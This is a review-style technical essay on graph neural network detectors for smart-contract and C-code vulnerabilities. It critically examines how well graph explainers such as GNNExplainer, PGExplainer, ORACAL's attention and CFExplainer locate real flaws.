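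On the validation graphs, the detector had a reported F1 score of 0.848, a recall of 86.5%, a precision of 80.5% and false alarms on 10.9% of the safe contracts. That precision and recall give an F1 of 0.834, so the 0.848 may come from a different point in training. In a full run of 250 rounds, F1 peaked at 0.851 and ended at 0.829. The detector looks respectable by any of these figures.

Its labels may be unreliable, however. *Reentrancy Detection in the Age of LLMs* (2026) reports that reentrancy has no agreed definition in practice and that machine-learning datasets inherit contradictory labels.

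Hondi and colleagues then read the script that turns source code into graphs. Zhuang and colleagues had described a graph built from the data and control dependencies between statements, but the published script uses a cruder method. It recognises a contract's state by looking for variable names from a fixed list of 47 entries, one of which is a duplicate. When a contract doesn't fit the list, the script still produces a graph, without warning that it may be incomplete or contain a node that matches no variable in the source.

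The script can also omit the graph edge from the outside caller's node to the withdrawal function, which represents the call that makes reentrancy possible. It draws this edge for some vulnerable contracts but not for others with the same flaw. For a well-known textbook example of reentrancy, it did not create the caller node.

To see whether this affects the verdict, Hondi and colleagues wrote a minimal exploitable contract whose balance variable is on the list, which ruled out the naming problem. The script created the caller node but did not connect it to any other node, so it could not influence them. The detector labelled the contract safe. It correctly flagged a similar contract from the training data, whose graph does have the caller node's edge.

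Hondi and colleagues conclude that the missing edge caused the error. That is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it. The detector misses 13.5% of the flawed validation contracts anyway, and it had trained on the contract it got right. They did not add the missing edge to the graph and rerun the detector, which would have been the obvious check. They acknowledge that they tested one system and did not measure how often real contracts run into these problems.

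They found that two differently written contracts with the same flaw got identical graphs, and they count this as a failure. That seems mistaken to me, because a good detector should treat the two alike. The problem is that the script matches them through its list of names, so it cannot be relied on to do so again.

An explainer could not have found any of this. Illuminati's masks multiply edges that are already in the graph, so a missing edge has no mask to adjust. If Illuminati explained the wrong "safe" verdict, it would distribute importance among the remaining nodes and edges. That explanation might be perfectly faithful to the model, but it would not show that the decisive relation was missing from the model's input. Someone has to compare the graph with the source code to find the omission.

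### Missing edges in bytecode

A detector that reads bytecode cannot depend on a list of variable names. For such a detector, the equivalent of the lost caller relation is a missing jump edge, such as the one from the CALL to the SSTORE in the bank's withdrawal function.

Contro and colleagues found that in 4% of contracts, Mythril detected edges missing from the graphs built by EtherSolve, the tool that supplied DLVA's graphs. The true share is probably higher, since Mythril explored only a few blocks of most contracts. Wang and colleagues, who built Esuer, attribute some of EtherSolve's missing edges to its tracking only jump addresses, which means it misses any edge whose target the code has to calculate.

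These gaps may be concentrated in certain kinds of contract. The only two contracts in which Esuer itself missed executed paths were both compiled with old versions of the compiler for Vyper, another contract language. A detector could therefore miss vulnerabilities in one group of contracts with little effect on its average score. Gaps can also go unreported. *eThor* includes a small program that two tools reconstruct wrongly without giving an error message.

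There is some evidence that the graphs used by rule-based checks affect their verdicts. On the 50 contracts with injected flaws, a reentrancy check built on Vandal's graphs found 31% of the cases, while the checks built on Esuer and EtherSolve found all of them. The Vandal check for a simpler flaw, which can be recognised without following the order of operations, found 98.9%. Vandal's graphs are known to lack edges, which is consistent with these results, but the checks themselves also differ.

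None of these studies passed its graphs to a trained detector, so the effect of missing jump edges on a detector's verdicts remains unmeasured. One could measure it without much difficulty by building graphs of the same contracts with two tools, training a copy of the detector on each set, and checking whether the copies disagree on more contracts than two copies trained on the same graphs do.

### How many warnings would be real

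Even with perfect graphs, GNNSCVulDetector's validation scores would not carry over to the open blockchain. Its precision of 80.5% depends on the share of contracts that are vulnerable, and the reported rates imply that about a third of the validation graphs were. If only 1% of contracts were vulnerable, its precision would be much lower.

- Of 10,000 contracts, 100 are flawed, and the detector flags about 87 of them.
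- The other 9,900 are safe, and it flags 10.9% of them, or about 1,079.
- That makes about 1,166 warnings, of which 87 are real. This is roughly 7 in 100.

The assumed 1% may be too high. *Turn the Rudder* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) ran five analysis tools, none of them a learned detector, on 139,424 distinct contracts with public source. At least one tool could process 123,215 of these, and the tools flagged 21,212 as reentrant. Fifty people then checked the flagged functions by hand and found that only 34 contracts were reentrant. The manual checking was itself difficult. Two experienced doctoral students rejected 83 of the 97 contracts that two trained students had both marked as reentrant.

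If 34 in 123,215 were the true rate, GNNSCVulDetector would raise about 13,400 false alarms for 29 correct warnings, so about one warning in 450 would be correct. The true rate is higher, because Zheng and colleagues checked only contracts that tools had flagged, and those tools found nothing in contracts that attackers had recently exploited through reentrancy. The detector would also do better if an auditor ran it only on functions that contain call.value, which Zhuang and colleagues found in about 1.6% of the functions they collected. All 34 confirmed cases involved that call, so the filter would have removed many safe contracts and kept all 34.

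## Graph explainers checked against the real flaw: the ISSTA 2023 study and ORACAL

When a warning is real, the auditor still has to find the flaw. One way to test whether an explainer shortens that search is to compare the code it highlights with code that experts know to be faulty. *Interpreters for GNN-Based Vulnerability Detection* (Hu, Wang and colleagues), presented at the software-testing conference ISSTA 2023, did this for C code, and *ORACAL* (Tran, Le and colleagues, 2026) did it for smart contracts. The overlap was low in both studies, but the explainers are not the only possible reason.

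### How the explainers choose what to highlight

*GNNExplainer* (2019) introduced the approach that Illuminati later extended, learning masks over a graph's edges and node features that preserve the detector's verdict. As *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021) formulates it, GNNExplainer looks for the subgraph G_S, with features X_S, that maximises the mutual information with the prediction Y:

MI(Y, (G_S, X_S)) = H(Y) − H(Y | G_S, X_S)

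H measures uncertainty. The first term is the same for every subgraph, so the explainer only has to reduce the second, which is the uncertainty that remains when the detector receives only the subgraph. The explainer starts from scratch for each graph.

PGExplainer, which *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020) introduced, trains one small network on many graphs. For each edge, this network takes the detector's internal numbers for the two connected nodes and returns a score ω. During training, PGExplainer turns the score into a random weight e, using a formula that *Explainability in subgraphs-enhanced Graph Neural Networks* (2022) sets out:

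e = σ((ω + log u − log(1 − u)) / τ)

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, σ maps the result to the same range, and a small τ pushes the weight towards 0 or 1. With ω = 2 and τ = 1, a draw of u = 0.5 gives a weight of 0.88 and a draw of u = 0.1 gives 0.45, so the edge usually keeps a high weight but sometimes gets a much lower one. Training rewards scores that preserve the verdict with few edges. The trained network can score a new graph without a new search.

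SubgraphX searches for a connected piece of the graph instead of scoring edges separately. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (2021) describes the method, which removes nodes step by step, uses a tree search to decide which removals to pursue, and ranks the remaining pieces by approximate Shapley values. The search tree grows exponentially with the size of the graph, which *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes as the method's main drawback.

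The other methods use the detector's internal values. GradCAM measures how strongly the verdict responds to the values in the last graph layer and uses these gradients to score the nodes. DeepLIFT and GNN-LRP are decomposition methods, which pass the final score back through the network and divide it among the inputs. DeepLIFT divides the difference between this score and the score for a neutral reference input, much as integrated gradients does with its baseline. GNN-LRP scores walks, the routes along which information passes between nodes, so in principle it could attribute the verdict to the path from a CALL to an SSTORE.

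### Deriving the true flaw from a patch

Hu and colleagues used BigVul, a collection with 11,834 flawed functions from 348 open-source C and C++ projects, together with the patches that fixed them. They treated the lines that each patch changed as the root cause. They then used Joern, a code-analysis tool, to follow the affected variables forward through the function and mark the later statements that depend on them.

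The ISSTA 2023 study's example is a function that adds a piece of an image to a page. The patch changes the type of new_height on line 11, because the original type allows a negative value. With a negative value, the check on line 13 fails, the page buffer is not enlarged, and line 19 writes past its end. The flaw spans lines 11, 13, 14, 15 and 19. All six explainers marked line 11 when explaining the verdict of the detector Devign. The table gives the explainers' full output, before any limit on its size, and compares it with marking all eleven lines that contain code.

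| Explainer | Lines marked | True flaw lines found, of 5 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 11 | 5 | 45% |
| PGExplainer | 8 | 4 | 44% |
| SubgraphX | 8 | 4 | 44% |
| GradCAM | 9 | 4 | 40% |
| GNN-LRP | 10 | 4 | 36% |
| GNNExplainer | 7 | 2 | 20% |
| Marking every line of code | 11 | 5 | 45% |

None of the six explainers did better than marking the whole function. In the main tests, Hu and colleagues therefore limited each explainer to its top 1% to 20% of nodes. They measured IoU and a looser score, which counts an explanation as correct if it includes at least one line that the patch changed. No explainer reached 70% on either score. GradCAM and DeepLIFT did best, and PGExplainer and SubgraphX did worst.

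The limit itself keeps IoU down. In the example, a fifth of the eleven lines is about two, and even if both were correct, IoU would be only 2/5, or 40%. The looser score does not have this problem, but it was also low.

The explainers also disagreed with each other. Hu and colleagues measured the agreement between two explanations as twice the number of shared lines divided by the sum of their line counts. Average agreement stayed below 35% for every detector, even at the 20% limit, where two random selections would have an agreement of about 20%.

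### Four detectors that barely work

The four detectors (Devign, Reveal, IVDetect and DeepWukong) had F1 scores of 62% to 65%, with recall of 74% to 86% but precision of only 52% to 54%. Hu and colleagues trained them on the flawed functions and the corresponding safe versions. If the test set contained equal numbers of both, a detector that flagged everything would have had an F1 of 67%, higher than any of the four. On that assumption, the detectors flagged between 64% and 78% of the safe functions.

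A detector that can hardly tell a flawed function from its repaired version has probably not learned what the flaw is, so the low IoU may be due to the detectors rather than the explainers. Hu and colleagues explained only correctly flagged functions, but this doesn't solve the problem, because a detector that flags most functions will flag many flawed ones for the wrong reason.

Hu and colleagues give a related explanation for the weak results of the methods that alter the graph. These methods depend on the detector's predictions for altered graphs, and those predictions are often wrong. They recommend improving the detectors first and then testing these explainers again.

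### Retrained detectors and renamed variables

Hu and colleagues also tested whether explanations stay the same when the detector changes slightly. They trained a second copy of each detector with small changes, such as a different batch size or fewer layers, which changed its F1 by less than five points. SubgraphX's explanations for the two copies agreed by around 80% on three of the four detectors. Agreement for GNN-LRP, DeepLIFT and GNNExplainer averaged below 40%.

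SubgraphX was the most stable explainer and among the least accurate. GNNExplainer's stability score of 100% on IVDetect is suspicious, because explanations that do not change at all after retraining may depend more on the graph than on the detector.

The second test used the same detector but changed the code. A tool called CloneGen rewrote each flawed function without changing what it does, using up to 15 kinds of edit, the first of which only renames variables. Hu and colleagues kept only the functions whose rewritten versions the detector still flagged, so the explanation could change but the verdict could not.

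PGExplainer had the highest agreement of any explainer, at just over 60% after renaming alone and over 35% after all 15 edits. GNNExplainer stayed below 25% after renaming, which is close to chance, and below 10% after all the edits. Hu and colleagues think PGExplainer did better because it trains on many functions, while GNNExplainer fits each function separately and picks up its noise.

The first ten edits had a fairly small effect because they barely change the graph's shape. Agreement fell sharply after the last five, which add nodes and edges and include inserting junk code and reordering independent statements. Part of this fall may come from the measurement, because inserted code shifts the line numbers and Hu and colleagues do not explain how they matched lines between the two versions.

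An unstable explanation could still be faithful, because variable names are part of these detectors' input and may influence their predictions. Faithful or not, it would be of little use to an auditor, since a variable's name doesn't affect whether a buffer overflows.

### High fidelity, wrong lines

In *Beyond Fidelity*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested ten explainers on seven detectors, including the four from the ISSTA study. They used both BigVul and SARD, a large set of test programs with known flaws. Their fidelity score, a graded measure related to PN, is the average fall in the detector's probability when they mask the highlighted code. They also counted how many lines each explainer found, both among those that trigger the flaw and among those that the fix changes. They compared the explainers with random selections, a baseline that Hu and colleagues' study lacks.

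An explainer with high fidelity could still miss the flaw. For IVDetect on SARD, GNNExplainer's fidelity was between 74% and 92%, depending on how many nodes it could mark, but it found only 7% to 64% of the triggering lines and 18% to 66% of the fixed ones. DeepLIFT had the highest fidelity on DeepWukong and Reveal but found fewer triggering lines than random selection. On BigVul, all five graph explainers found fewer fixed lines than random selection when they explained Reveal and Devign.

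Cheng and colleagues then masked the real flaw instead of the highlighted code. In IVDetect, masking the lines that the fix changes lowered the probability by 0.21 on average, while masking the triggering lines lowered it by only about 0.03. This makes sense, because the triggering line usually remains after the repair, and the detector learns what distinguishes the vulnerable version from the repaired one, which is mainly the fix.

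Cheng and colleagues next found that the detectors usually failed to recognise repairs that differed from the standard one. In a typical SARD flaw, a program copies 100 bytes from a buffer that holds 50, and the standard fix enlarges the buffer. For each of the six flaw types, they took 100 functions that the detectors had correctly flagged and repaired them in other ways, for example by copying only 50 bytes. The detectors recognised only 10% to 32% of these repaired functions as safe, 55 to 87 percentage points below their results on the standard fixes.

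DeepWukong's predictions even depended on how variables were numbered. Its preprocessing replaces variable names with labels such as VAR1 and VAR2, and sometimes numbers them differently in the flawed and fixed versions of a function. When Cheng and colleagues changed the numbering by hand in one pair, DeepWukong misclassified both functions.

The results of Cheng and colleagues show that fidelity cannot be used to measure usefulness, but their conclusion that it is unsuitable for judging explanations in vulnerability detection goes too far. An explainer that reveals a detector's reliance on the numbering of variables should have high fidelity and low line coverage.

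### Hardened detectors

If small changes to the input disturb explanations, a detector trained to withstand such changes might give steadier explanations. Lukyanov, Sazonov and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness questions the interpretability of graph neural networks*, tested seven defences on GNNs that classify the nodes of citation and purchase networks. The defences include adversarial training, in which the model trains on deliberately disturbed inputs, and the removal of suspicious edges. They explained the models with GNNExplainer because SubgraphX needed more than two days for a single node on four of the five networks.

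Every defence made the explanations more stable. On citation networks with two-layer models, the average distance between the explanations for an input and for a slightly disturbed copy of it fell from 1.50 to between 0.16 and 0.30. But GNNExplainer also gave a non-zero weight to far fewer features, 2% or less with a defence compared with 35% without one. Two nearly empty explanations are close together whichever features they highlight, so much of the gain in stability may come from the explanations being smaller.

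Fidelity mostly rose as well, except in three-layer models on purchase networks, where it fell from 92.5% to about 85%, a drop smaller than the variation between runs. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) similarly notes that adversarial training can reduce the fidelity of explanations for data other than images. Another approach is to make the explainer itself robust. *ATEX-CF* (2026) credits XGNNCert, a 2025 method, with the first certified guarantee of stable explanations for models that classify whole graphs, as contract detectors do.

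### From C code to bytecode

Renaming a variable in a Solidity contract leaves its instructions unchanged, so the simplest of the edits in the ISSTA study does not affect a bytecode detector. However, different compiler versions and optimisation settings can reorder instructions, share or duplicate blocks and add checks, even when the source is the same. These changes resemble the study's last five edits, which altered the graph's shape and did the most damage.

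A simple experiment could test how much compiler differences disturb explanations of bytecode detectors, which is still an open question. One could compile the same vulnerable contracts with several compiler versions, explain each verdict, and check whether the highlights fall on the same source code. The compiler's source maps, which link instructions to source lines, could be used for this comparison and would avoid the problem of shifted line numbers.

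Evidence from other compiled programs is limited. *On the Consistency of GNN Explanations for Malware Detection* (Shokouhinejad, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) explains GNN predictions on control-flow graphs of malware and reports that the explanations are reliable on measures of fidelity and consistency. These measures do not test whether an explanation identifies the harmful code.

The results on unfamiliar repairs probably matter more for smart contracts than those on variable names. A detector trained mostly on contracts that fix reentrancy by reordering may keep flagging contracts that use a lock instead. An explainer could then faithfully highlight the CALL and the SSTORE in a safe contract.

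### ORACAL: separating indicators from artefacts

ORACAL tries to prevent a detector from relying on accidental features of its training data. It needs Solidity source, from which it builds graphs of how data flows and which functions call which. It extracts the control-flow graph from the compiled bytecode with EtherSolve, which DLVA also uses, and joins the three graphs into one. GraphCodeBERT, a model pre-trained on code, turns each node into 768 numbers.

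ORACAL then selects up to 50 connected nodes that seem important, judging partly by their position in the graph. It sends them to Google's language model Gemini 3 Flash, along with passages retrieved from Solidity documentation, lists of known flaws and audit reports. Gemini writes short notes on what each node does and what could go wrong there, such as "Potential reentrancy point (state update post-loop)." GraphCodeBERT also converts these notes into numbers.

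Tran and colleagues call the next step causal attention. One branch of the network, the causal one, encodes Gemini's notes. The other, the spurious one, encodes the original code features. The network learns how much weight to give each branch at every node, passes the combination through the graph layers, and takes its verdict from the causal branch's classifier. Training minimises a sum of four terms:

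L = L_sup + 0.1 L_unif + 0.5 L_causal + 0.2 L_contra

- L_sup trains the causal branch to predict the correct flaws.
- L_unif pushes the spurious branch's prediction towards 0.5 for every flaw, so that it cannot decide anything by itself.
- L_causal combines the causal features of one contract with the spurious features of another and still demands the first contract's label.
- L_contra keeps the two branches' representations at least a set distance apart, so that they do not become copies of each other.

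Suppose most flawed contracts in the training data came from an old compiler. L_causal may pair a flawed contract with the spurious features of a contract from a new compiler, and the network must still classify it as flawed. Relying on compiler traces then no longer helps, provided that these traces are in the spurious branch.

The weak point is that Tran and colleagues decide in advance which features are causal, instead of having the network discover them. They treat Gemini's notes as causal and the code as spurious. But a note could repeat an artefact, and the code contains a real indicator of reentrancy, the order of a CALL and an SSTORE.

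Causal training nevertheless raised macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the different flaws, from 87.2% to 91.3% on SoliAudit, the main training collection. It added 6.2 points on DAppScan and 5.6 points on LLMAV, neither of which ORACAL had trained on. If the method suppresses artefacts, its gains should be larger on new data, as they were here. Causal training still added 2.6 points without Gemini's notes, which is hard to reconcile with the description of a causal branch that receives only those notes.

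### What the 91% covers

The 91.28% score comes from the version that uses notes only on the graph's edges. It covers four flaws: arithmetic errors, denial of service, unchecked low-level calls and reliance on block timestamps. Tran and colleagues left out reentrancy because two of the test collections contained too few cases, 8 in one and 49 in the other.

Arithmetic errors inflate the average. In SoliAudit, 92% of the contracts have this label, so a detector that always reported an arithmetic error would have an F1 of 96% for that label, compared with ORACAL's 97%. The F1 scores on the other collections are more informative because the labels there are more balanced.

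| Flaw | CGT | DAppScan | LLMAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic errors | 98.2% | 69.6% | 86.2% |
| Unchecked low-level calls | 87.7% | 83.3% | 78.9% |
| Denial of service | 88.2% | 76.1% | 77.3% |
| Timestamp reliance | 92.1% | 78.0% | 81.7% |
| Macro F1 | 91.8% | 77.1% | 81.3% |

CGT also supplied training contracts, so only the last two columns test ORACAL on new collections. DAppScan, which draws on professional audit reports, has 124 usable contracts, only three of which contain unchecked low-level calls. LLMAV is the hand-marked collection by Salzano and colleagues. Tran and colleagues removed 1,052 of its contracts whose addresses also appeared in the training data, leaving 1,029. This does not remove identical contracts at different addresses, which are very common on Ethereum.

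### What the 33% means

LLMAV and DAppScan also mark where the flaws are. Tran and colleagues tested PGExplainer, GNNExplainer and AttentionExplainer, which ranks nodes by the detector's own attention weights. For each prediction, they took the ten nodes that each explainer scored highest, mapped them to source lines, and compared these lines with the marked ones.

| Explainer | Highlighted lines that were relevant, LLMAV | Marked lines found, LLMAV | IoU, LLMAV | IoU, DAppScan |
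|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer | 40.9% | 44.9% | 32.5% | 30.9% |
| GNNExplainer | 35.9% | 39.7% | 28.0% | 26.1% |
| AttentionExplainer | 27.9% | 31.6% | 19.2% | 17.1% |

PGExplainer ranked first in ORACAL but was among the worst on IoU in the ISSTA study. This may be because it uses a single network, which can learn four kinds of flaw more easily than the many kinds in BigVul.

The 32.5% should not be compared directly with the 91.28%, although Tran and colleagues give both in their abstract. They calculated the 32.5% on LLMAV, for a version of ORACAL with all of Gemini's notes. On LLMAV, the version that adds notes to both nodes and edges has a macro F1 of about 80%. The gap between 80% and 32.5% is smaller but still large, and it also compares different abilities, since F1 measures how well a model detects whether a contract has a flaw and IoU measures how well it locates the flaw.

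An IoU of 32.5% can sound worse than it is. The LLMAV contracts average 226 lines, so ten random lines would rarely have 41% relevance unless the marked flaws took up much of the code. Tran and colleagues include no random baseline to settle this. Starting with the highlighted lines will usually save an auditor time if even a few of them lead to the flaw, but there is no figure for how often at least one does.

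Still, PGExplainer missed more than half of the marked lines, and more than half of what it highlighted was irrelevant. The fixed limit of ten nodes could explain either error in a given contract, but is unlikely to explain both. The errors may come from PGExplainer or from ORACAL itself, and Tran and colleagues did not test which by removing the highlighted nodes and rerunning the detector. They found that altering up to 10% of a graph's edges lowers ORACAL's F1 by only two to three points, but they did not check whether the explanations changed. In the ISSTA study, explanations changed even when the verdict stayed the same.

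Their worked example is a contract that sends ether in three places without checking whether the payments succeed. PGExplainer highlighted all three payments and most of the surrounding code that experts had marked, a much better match than its average. AttentionExplainer also highlighted the payments, but it included the first line, the pragma, which specifies the compiler versions that can be used for a Solidity file.

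Tran and colleagues count the pragma as noise because it has nothing to do with unchecked payments. They may be right, since attention weights are unreliable. But ORACAL could also be using the compiler version as a shortcut. Solidity has checked arithmetic automatically since version 0.8, so older contracts are more likely to contain arithmetic errors, and because the same network judges all four flaws, that correlation could affect its results for unchecked payments. If ORACAL does use the pragma, AttentionExplainer was right to mark it, and causal attention failed to filter it out. A first test would be to remove the pragma node and rerun the detector.

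## Asking what would reverse the verdict: CFExplainer

Deleting ORACAL's pragma node and rerunning the detector would test one guess about what the verdict depends on. A counterfactual explainer automates such tests by searching for the smallest change that removes the warning. *Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Detection* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced CFExplainer, which does this for GNNs that look for flaws in C and C++ functions.

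### The case for counterfactuals

Chu and colleagues argue that highlighting statements doesn't show a developer how changing the code would affect the verdict. Their example is a flaw in FFmpeg, a program for processing video, that let a remote server run its own code on a user's machine. The server sends the size of the next chunk of data, and FFmpeg reads this number without checking whether it is negative. A later line uses it to calculate how much to read, and a negative result leads FFmpeg to write past the end of a buffer.

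In the CFExplainer paper's example, a conventional explainer highlights the lines that write to the buffer, and the developer has to trace the bad value back from there. The counterfactual search finds that the detector stops warning when one edge is removed, the edge that carries the chunk size into the calculation, so the developer knows to check that value.

Cito, Murali and colleagues (2021) had made a similar case at Facebook in *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code*, arguing that a counterfactual shows which parts of the code a model reacts to and how to change them.

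### Which edges to cut

CFExplainer works on a graph whose nodes are statements and whose edges show which statements control others or supply them with data. Like GNNExplainer and Illuminati, it learns a mask M, which σ turns into edge weights between 0 and 1. Applied to the edges A, these weights give a weakened graph:

Ã = A × σ(M)

The other two explainers adjust the mask to preserve the verdict. CFExplainer adjusts it to overturn the verdict, by minimising

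L = α × P(ŷ | Ã) + (1 − α) × D(Ã, A)

P is the probability that the detector still assigns to its original verdict ŷ, and D measures how far the weakened graph is from the original. The setting α balances the two, with higher values favouring a reversed verdict even if that takes many cuts.

After adjusting edge weights for 800 rounds per function, CFExplainer removes the eight edges with the lowest weights, and these edges are the explanation. Weights can be fractional during the search, but in the final step each edge is either kept or removed, so the removal doesn't always reverse the verdict. PN measures how often it does.

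CFExplainer then tries all 255 combinations of the eight edges and keeps those whose removal reverses the verdict. The developer gets a list of alternative sets of edges and the statements they connect. For a flaw in the network tool tcpdump, the smallest set pointed to a line that copies text into a buffer without making sure the text ends properly. The official fix corrects that copy.

Chu and colleagues describe the detector as a black box that CFExplainer only queries. But CFExplainer adjusts its mask by gradient descent, which requires differentiating through the network, so an auditor who receives only a vendor's verdicts could not use the method as described.

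### A small lead over GNNExplainer

Chu and colleagues tested CFExplainer on four GNN detectors trained on BigVul, the dataset Hu and colleagues used in the ISSTA 2023 study. The detectors reached F1 scores of 51% to 56% and accuracies of 71% to 72%. Chu and colleagues call their data balanced, but these scores are possible together only if about a third of the test functions were vulnerable. The detectors had therefore learned little, because on such a test set calling every function safe would have been 67% accurate and flagging every function would have given an F1 of 50%.

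The comparison covered the same six explainers as the ISSTA study, each limited to eight edges, on flawed functions that the detectors had correctly flagged. In the table, a hit is an explanation that includes at least one line the official fix deleted or changed. Line F1 combines the share of highlighted lines that the fix changed with the share of changed lines that the explainer highlighted.

| Detector | Hits, CFExplainer | Hits, GNNExplainer | Line F1, CFExplainer | Line F1, GNNExplainer |
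|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 61.2% | 59.1% | 17.8% | 17.3% |
| GGNN | 61.3% | 61.3% | 18.5% | 18.8% |
| GIN | 60.1% | 53.4% | 18.0% | 15.1% |
| GraphConv | 53.8% | 53.1% | 16.3% | 16.3% |

Chu and colleagues report that CFExplainer's hit rate was 12% to 28% higher than the average of the six other explainers. These are relative gains, and weak performers such as SubgraphX pull the average down. Against GNNExplainer, CFExplainer has a clear lead only on GIN. They also picked the best α for each detector, apparently using the same functions on which they report results, while the other explainers kept settings from earlier research. This difference in tuning alone could explain a lead of a point or two.

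The fix changed only about one in seven of the highlighted lines, partly because eight edges can touch up to sixteen statements, while a fix often changes only a few. Chu and colleagues did not include a random selection of edges, which would have shown how much of the score is chance. On BigVul, Cheng and colleagues had found that random selection sometimes beat the graph explainers.

CFExplainer did better on PN, where it led all six on every detector and at every explanation size. This is expected of an explainer that searches directly for reversals, and it is reasonable evidence that the cuts matter to the detector.

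### Graphs that no compiler would produce

Removing edges can produce a graph that corresponds to no program. In the bank's faulty withdrawal function, a detector that has learned to look for a path from the CALL to the SSTORE would drop its warning if the edge for a successful payment were removed. The remaining graph has a conditional jump with one exit, which compilers don't normally produce, and read literally it describes a bank where every withdrawal fails. The real repair moves the SSTORE into an earlier block, which a mask that can only weaken existing edges cannot express. Such a mask also could not show the auditor of a greedy contract that adding a way to withdraw the ether would clear the warning.

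Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023) measured this problem in *GNNX-BENCH*, testing four counterfactual explainers other than CFExplainer on graphs of molecules, proteins and social networks and on synthetic graphs. Real molecules are almost always in one piece. On the largest molecule collection in this check, they expected about 233 of the molecules altered by RCExplainer to be in one piece, and found 70. For CF², they expected about 207 and found none.

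The explainers also often failed to find any change that reversed the verdict. RCExplainer was the best overall at explaining classifications of whole graphs, the task closest to flagging a contract, yet it failed on 40% of the graphs in two of the six collections and on 72% to 96% in the other four. Its failure rate depended heavily on the network it was explaining. On one collection of molecules, it was 10% for one GNN design and 93% for another.

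Supporters can fairly reply that a cut edge is meant to point to suspicious code, not to serve as a patch, but CFExplainer is only slightly better than GNNExplainer at pointing to such code. A stronger reply is to search only among plausible programs. Cito and colleagues hide a few words of the code and have a language model fill the gaps, so that the altered code resembles what a developer might have written. On 11 code changes, they compared this method with one that only deletes words, judging the explanations first by agreement with an expert's reasons and then by brevity. Replacement won or tied in ten cases, and deletion won or tied in two. They had started with 30 changes and dropped those for which they found no counterfactual of at most five words.

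### Several answers to one question

Many different small changes can reverse the same verdict. The method of Cito and colleagues produced between 1 and 124 counterfactuals for each of those 11 code changes, and they show a user at most five. The supporters regard this variety as an advantage. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), which concerns image classifiers, recommends a set of counterfactuals that together reveal everything the classifier relies on, each ideally changing a single concept.

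A list of reversals doesn't show an auditor which one is the flaw, and a rerun might produce a different list. Kosan and colleagues trained RCExplainer from three random starting points and report similarities of 0.84 to 1.0 between the results. These figures compare the whole altered graphs, not the cuts, so they can be high even when the runs remove different edges. A typical molecule in the larger collection has about 30 edges. If two runs each remove a different edge, the altered molecules still share 28 of the 30 edges, a similarity of 0.93. The 0.96 to 0.98 reported for that collection therefore doesn't show how often the runs chose the same edge.

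### A reversed verdict is not a repaired flaw

Cito and colleagues require a counterfactual to change the correct answer as well as the model's verdict, and the altered code must look natural. A change that only fools the model is an adversarial example. They concede that no algorithm can check whether the correct answer has changed, and rely on the model being accurate on natural code. The four detectors that CFExplainer explained miss about half of the flawed functions, so they don't meet this condition.

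Detectors can also keep warning after a real repair. In *Are We Learning the Right Features?*, Das, Fabiha and colleagues (2025) edited C programs and ran five detectors on the results. Only about 2% of the edits that kept the flaw changed the verdict, which is good, but about 84% of the edits that removed the flaw left the "vulnerable" verdict in place. For those programs, the repair is not a counterfactual because it doesn't reverse the verdict, and any edit that does must change something besides the flaw.

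In *Mitigating fix reversal*, Bian, Li and colleagues (2026) found one such factor, function length. In 81% of the training pairs they examined, the fixed version was longer than the flawed one, usually because a fix adds code. When a fix lengthened a function by more than 15%, CodeBERT gave the flawed version the higher vulnerability score in only 26% of cases. In one example, adding wordless comments to a flawed function raised its score past the alarm threshold. A counterfactual explainer could faithfully report that removing those comments clears the warning.

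Their own method, CFVul, trains on pairs of flawed and fixed functions at a common length, so the model can't use length to tell them apart. It ranked the flawed version higher in 59% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, and this was the best result in their comparison.

### What a shortcut is worth to an auditor

A counterfactual that exposes a shortcut such as length mainly helps the detector's developer, as does an explanation that highlights compiler metadata. Cito and colleagues think counterfactuals can help users too, because a nonsensical one suggests that the warning is wrong. They showed three Facebook staff 30 predictions about code changes with counterfactuals. In 26 cases the participants correctly judged whether the model was right, and in 25 they found the explanation useful. The study had no comparison group that saw only the predictions, so it is hard to say how much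 the counterfactuals contributed.

It is also risky in security to assume that a warning is false because the detector gave it for a silly reason. If a detector recognises old compiler versions, the counterfactual would be a different version number. An auditor who therefore dismissed its warning about the bank's contract would miss a real reentrancy flaw. The counterfactual justifies only ignoring the detector's verdict, whether or not it reports a flaw, and checking the contract by other means.

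### Training the detector first: Coca and VISION

If a counterfactual is only as good as the detector, improving the detector should improve the explanations. Cao, Lo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Coca*, using C and C++ functions. They rewrote the functions with six kinds of edit that preserve behaviour, such as renaming variables, reordering independent statements and swapping one type of loop for another. They trained detectors to give the original and the rewritten copy similar internal vectors. F1 rose by 3.6 to 5.0 points for three detectors, which had started with low scores of between 27% and 35%.

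Coca's explainer looks for a small part of the graph that is both sufficient and necessary for the verdict. The table shows the results for ReVeal, one of the trained detectors, on functions with marked flaws.

| Explainer | Highlighted lines that were relevant | Marked lines found | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 23.1% | 47.3% | 17.1% |
| PGExplainer | 26.8% | 51.3% | 21.4% |
| CF-GNNExplainer (counterfactual only) | 39.1% | 34.7% | 28.7% |
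| Coca | 49.5% | 58.4% | 45.0% |

The purely counterfactual explainer highlights fewer irrelevant lines but misses more of the flaw, since the smallest change that reverses a verdict may touch only one part of the flaw. Retraining the detector also helped. Coca's explainer had an IoU of 34.4% with the original ReVeal, and the IoU of a competing method, P2IM, rose from 28.9% to 36.3% when it explained the retrained detector. This supports Hu and colleagues' advice to improve detectors before judging explainers. However, the six edits barely change a function's length, so this training does little to stop a detector from using length as a shortcut.

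Cao and colleagues also asked five people to rate ten explanations each. The raters found 86% informative enough and 94% concise enough, but they could already see the marked flaw, so we can't tell from the ratings whether Coca would have helped them find it.

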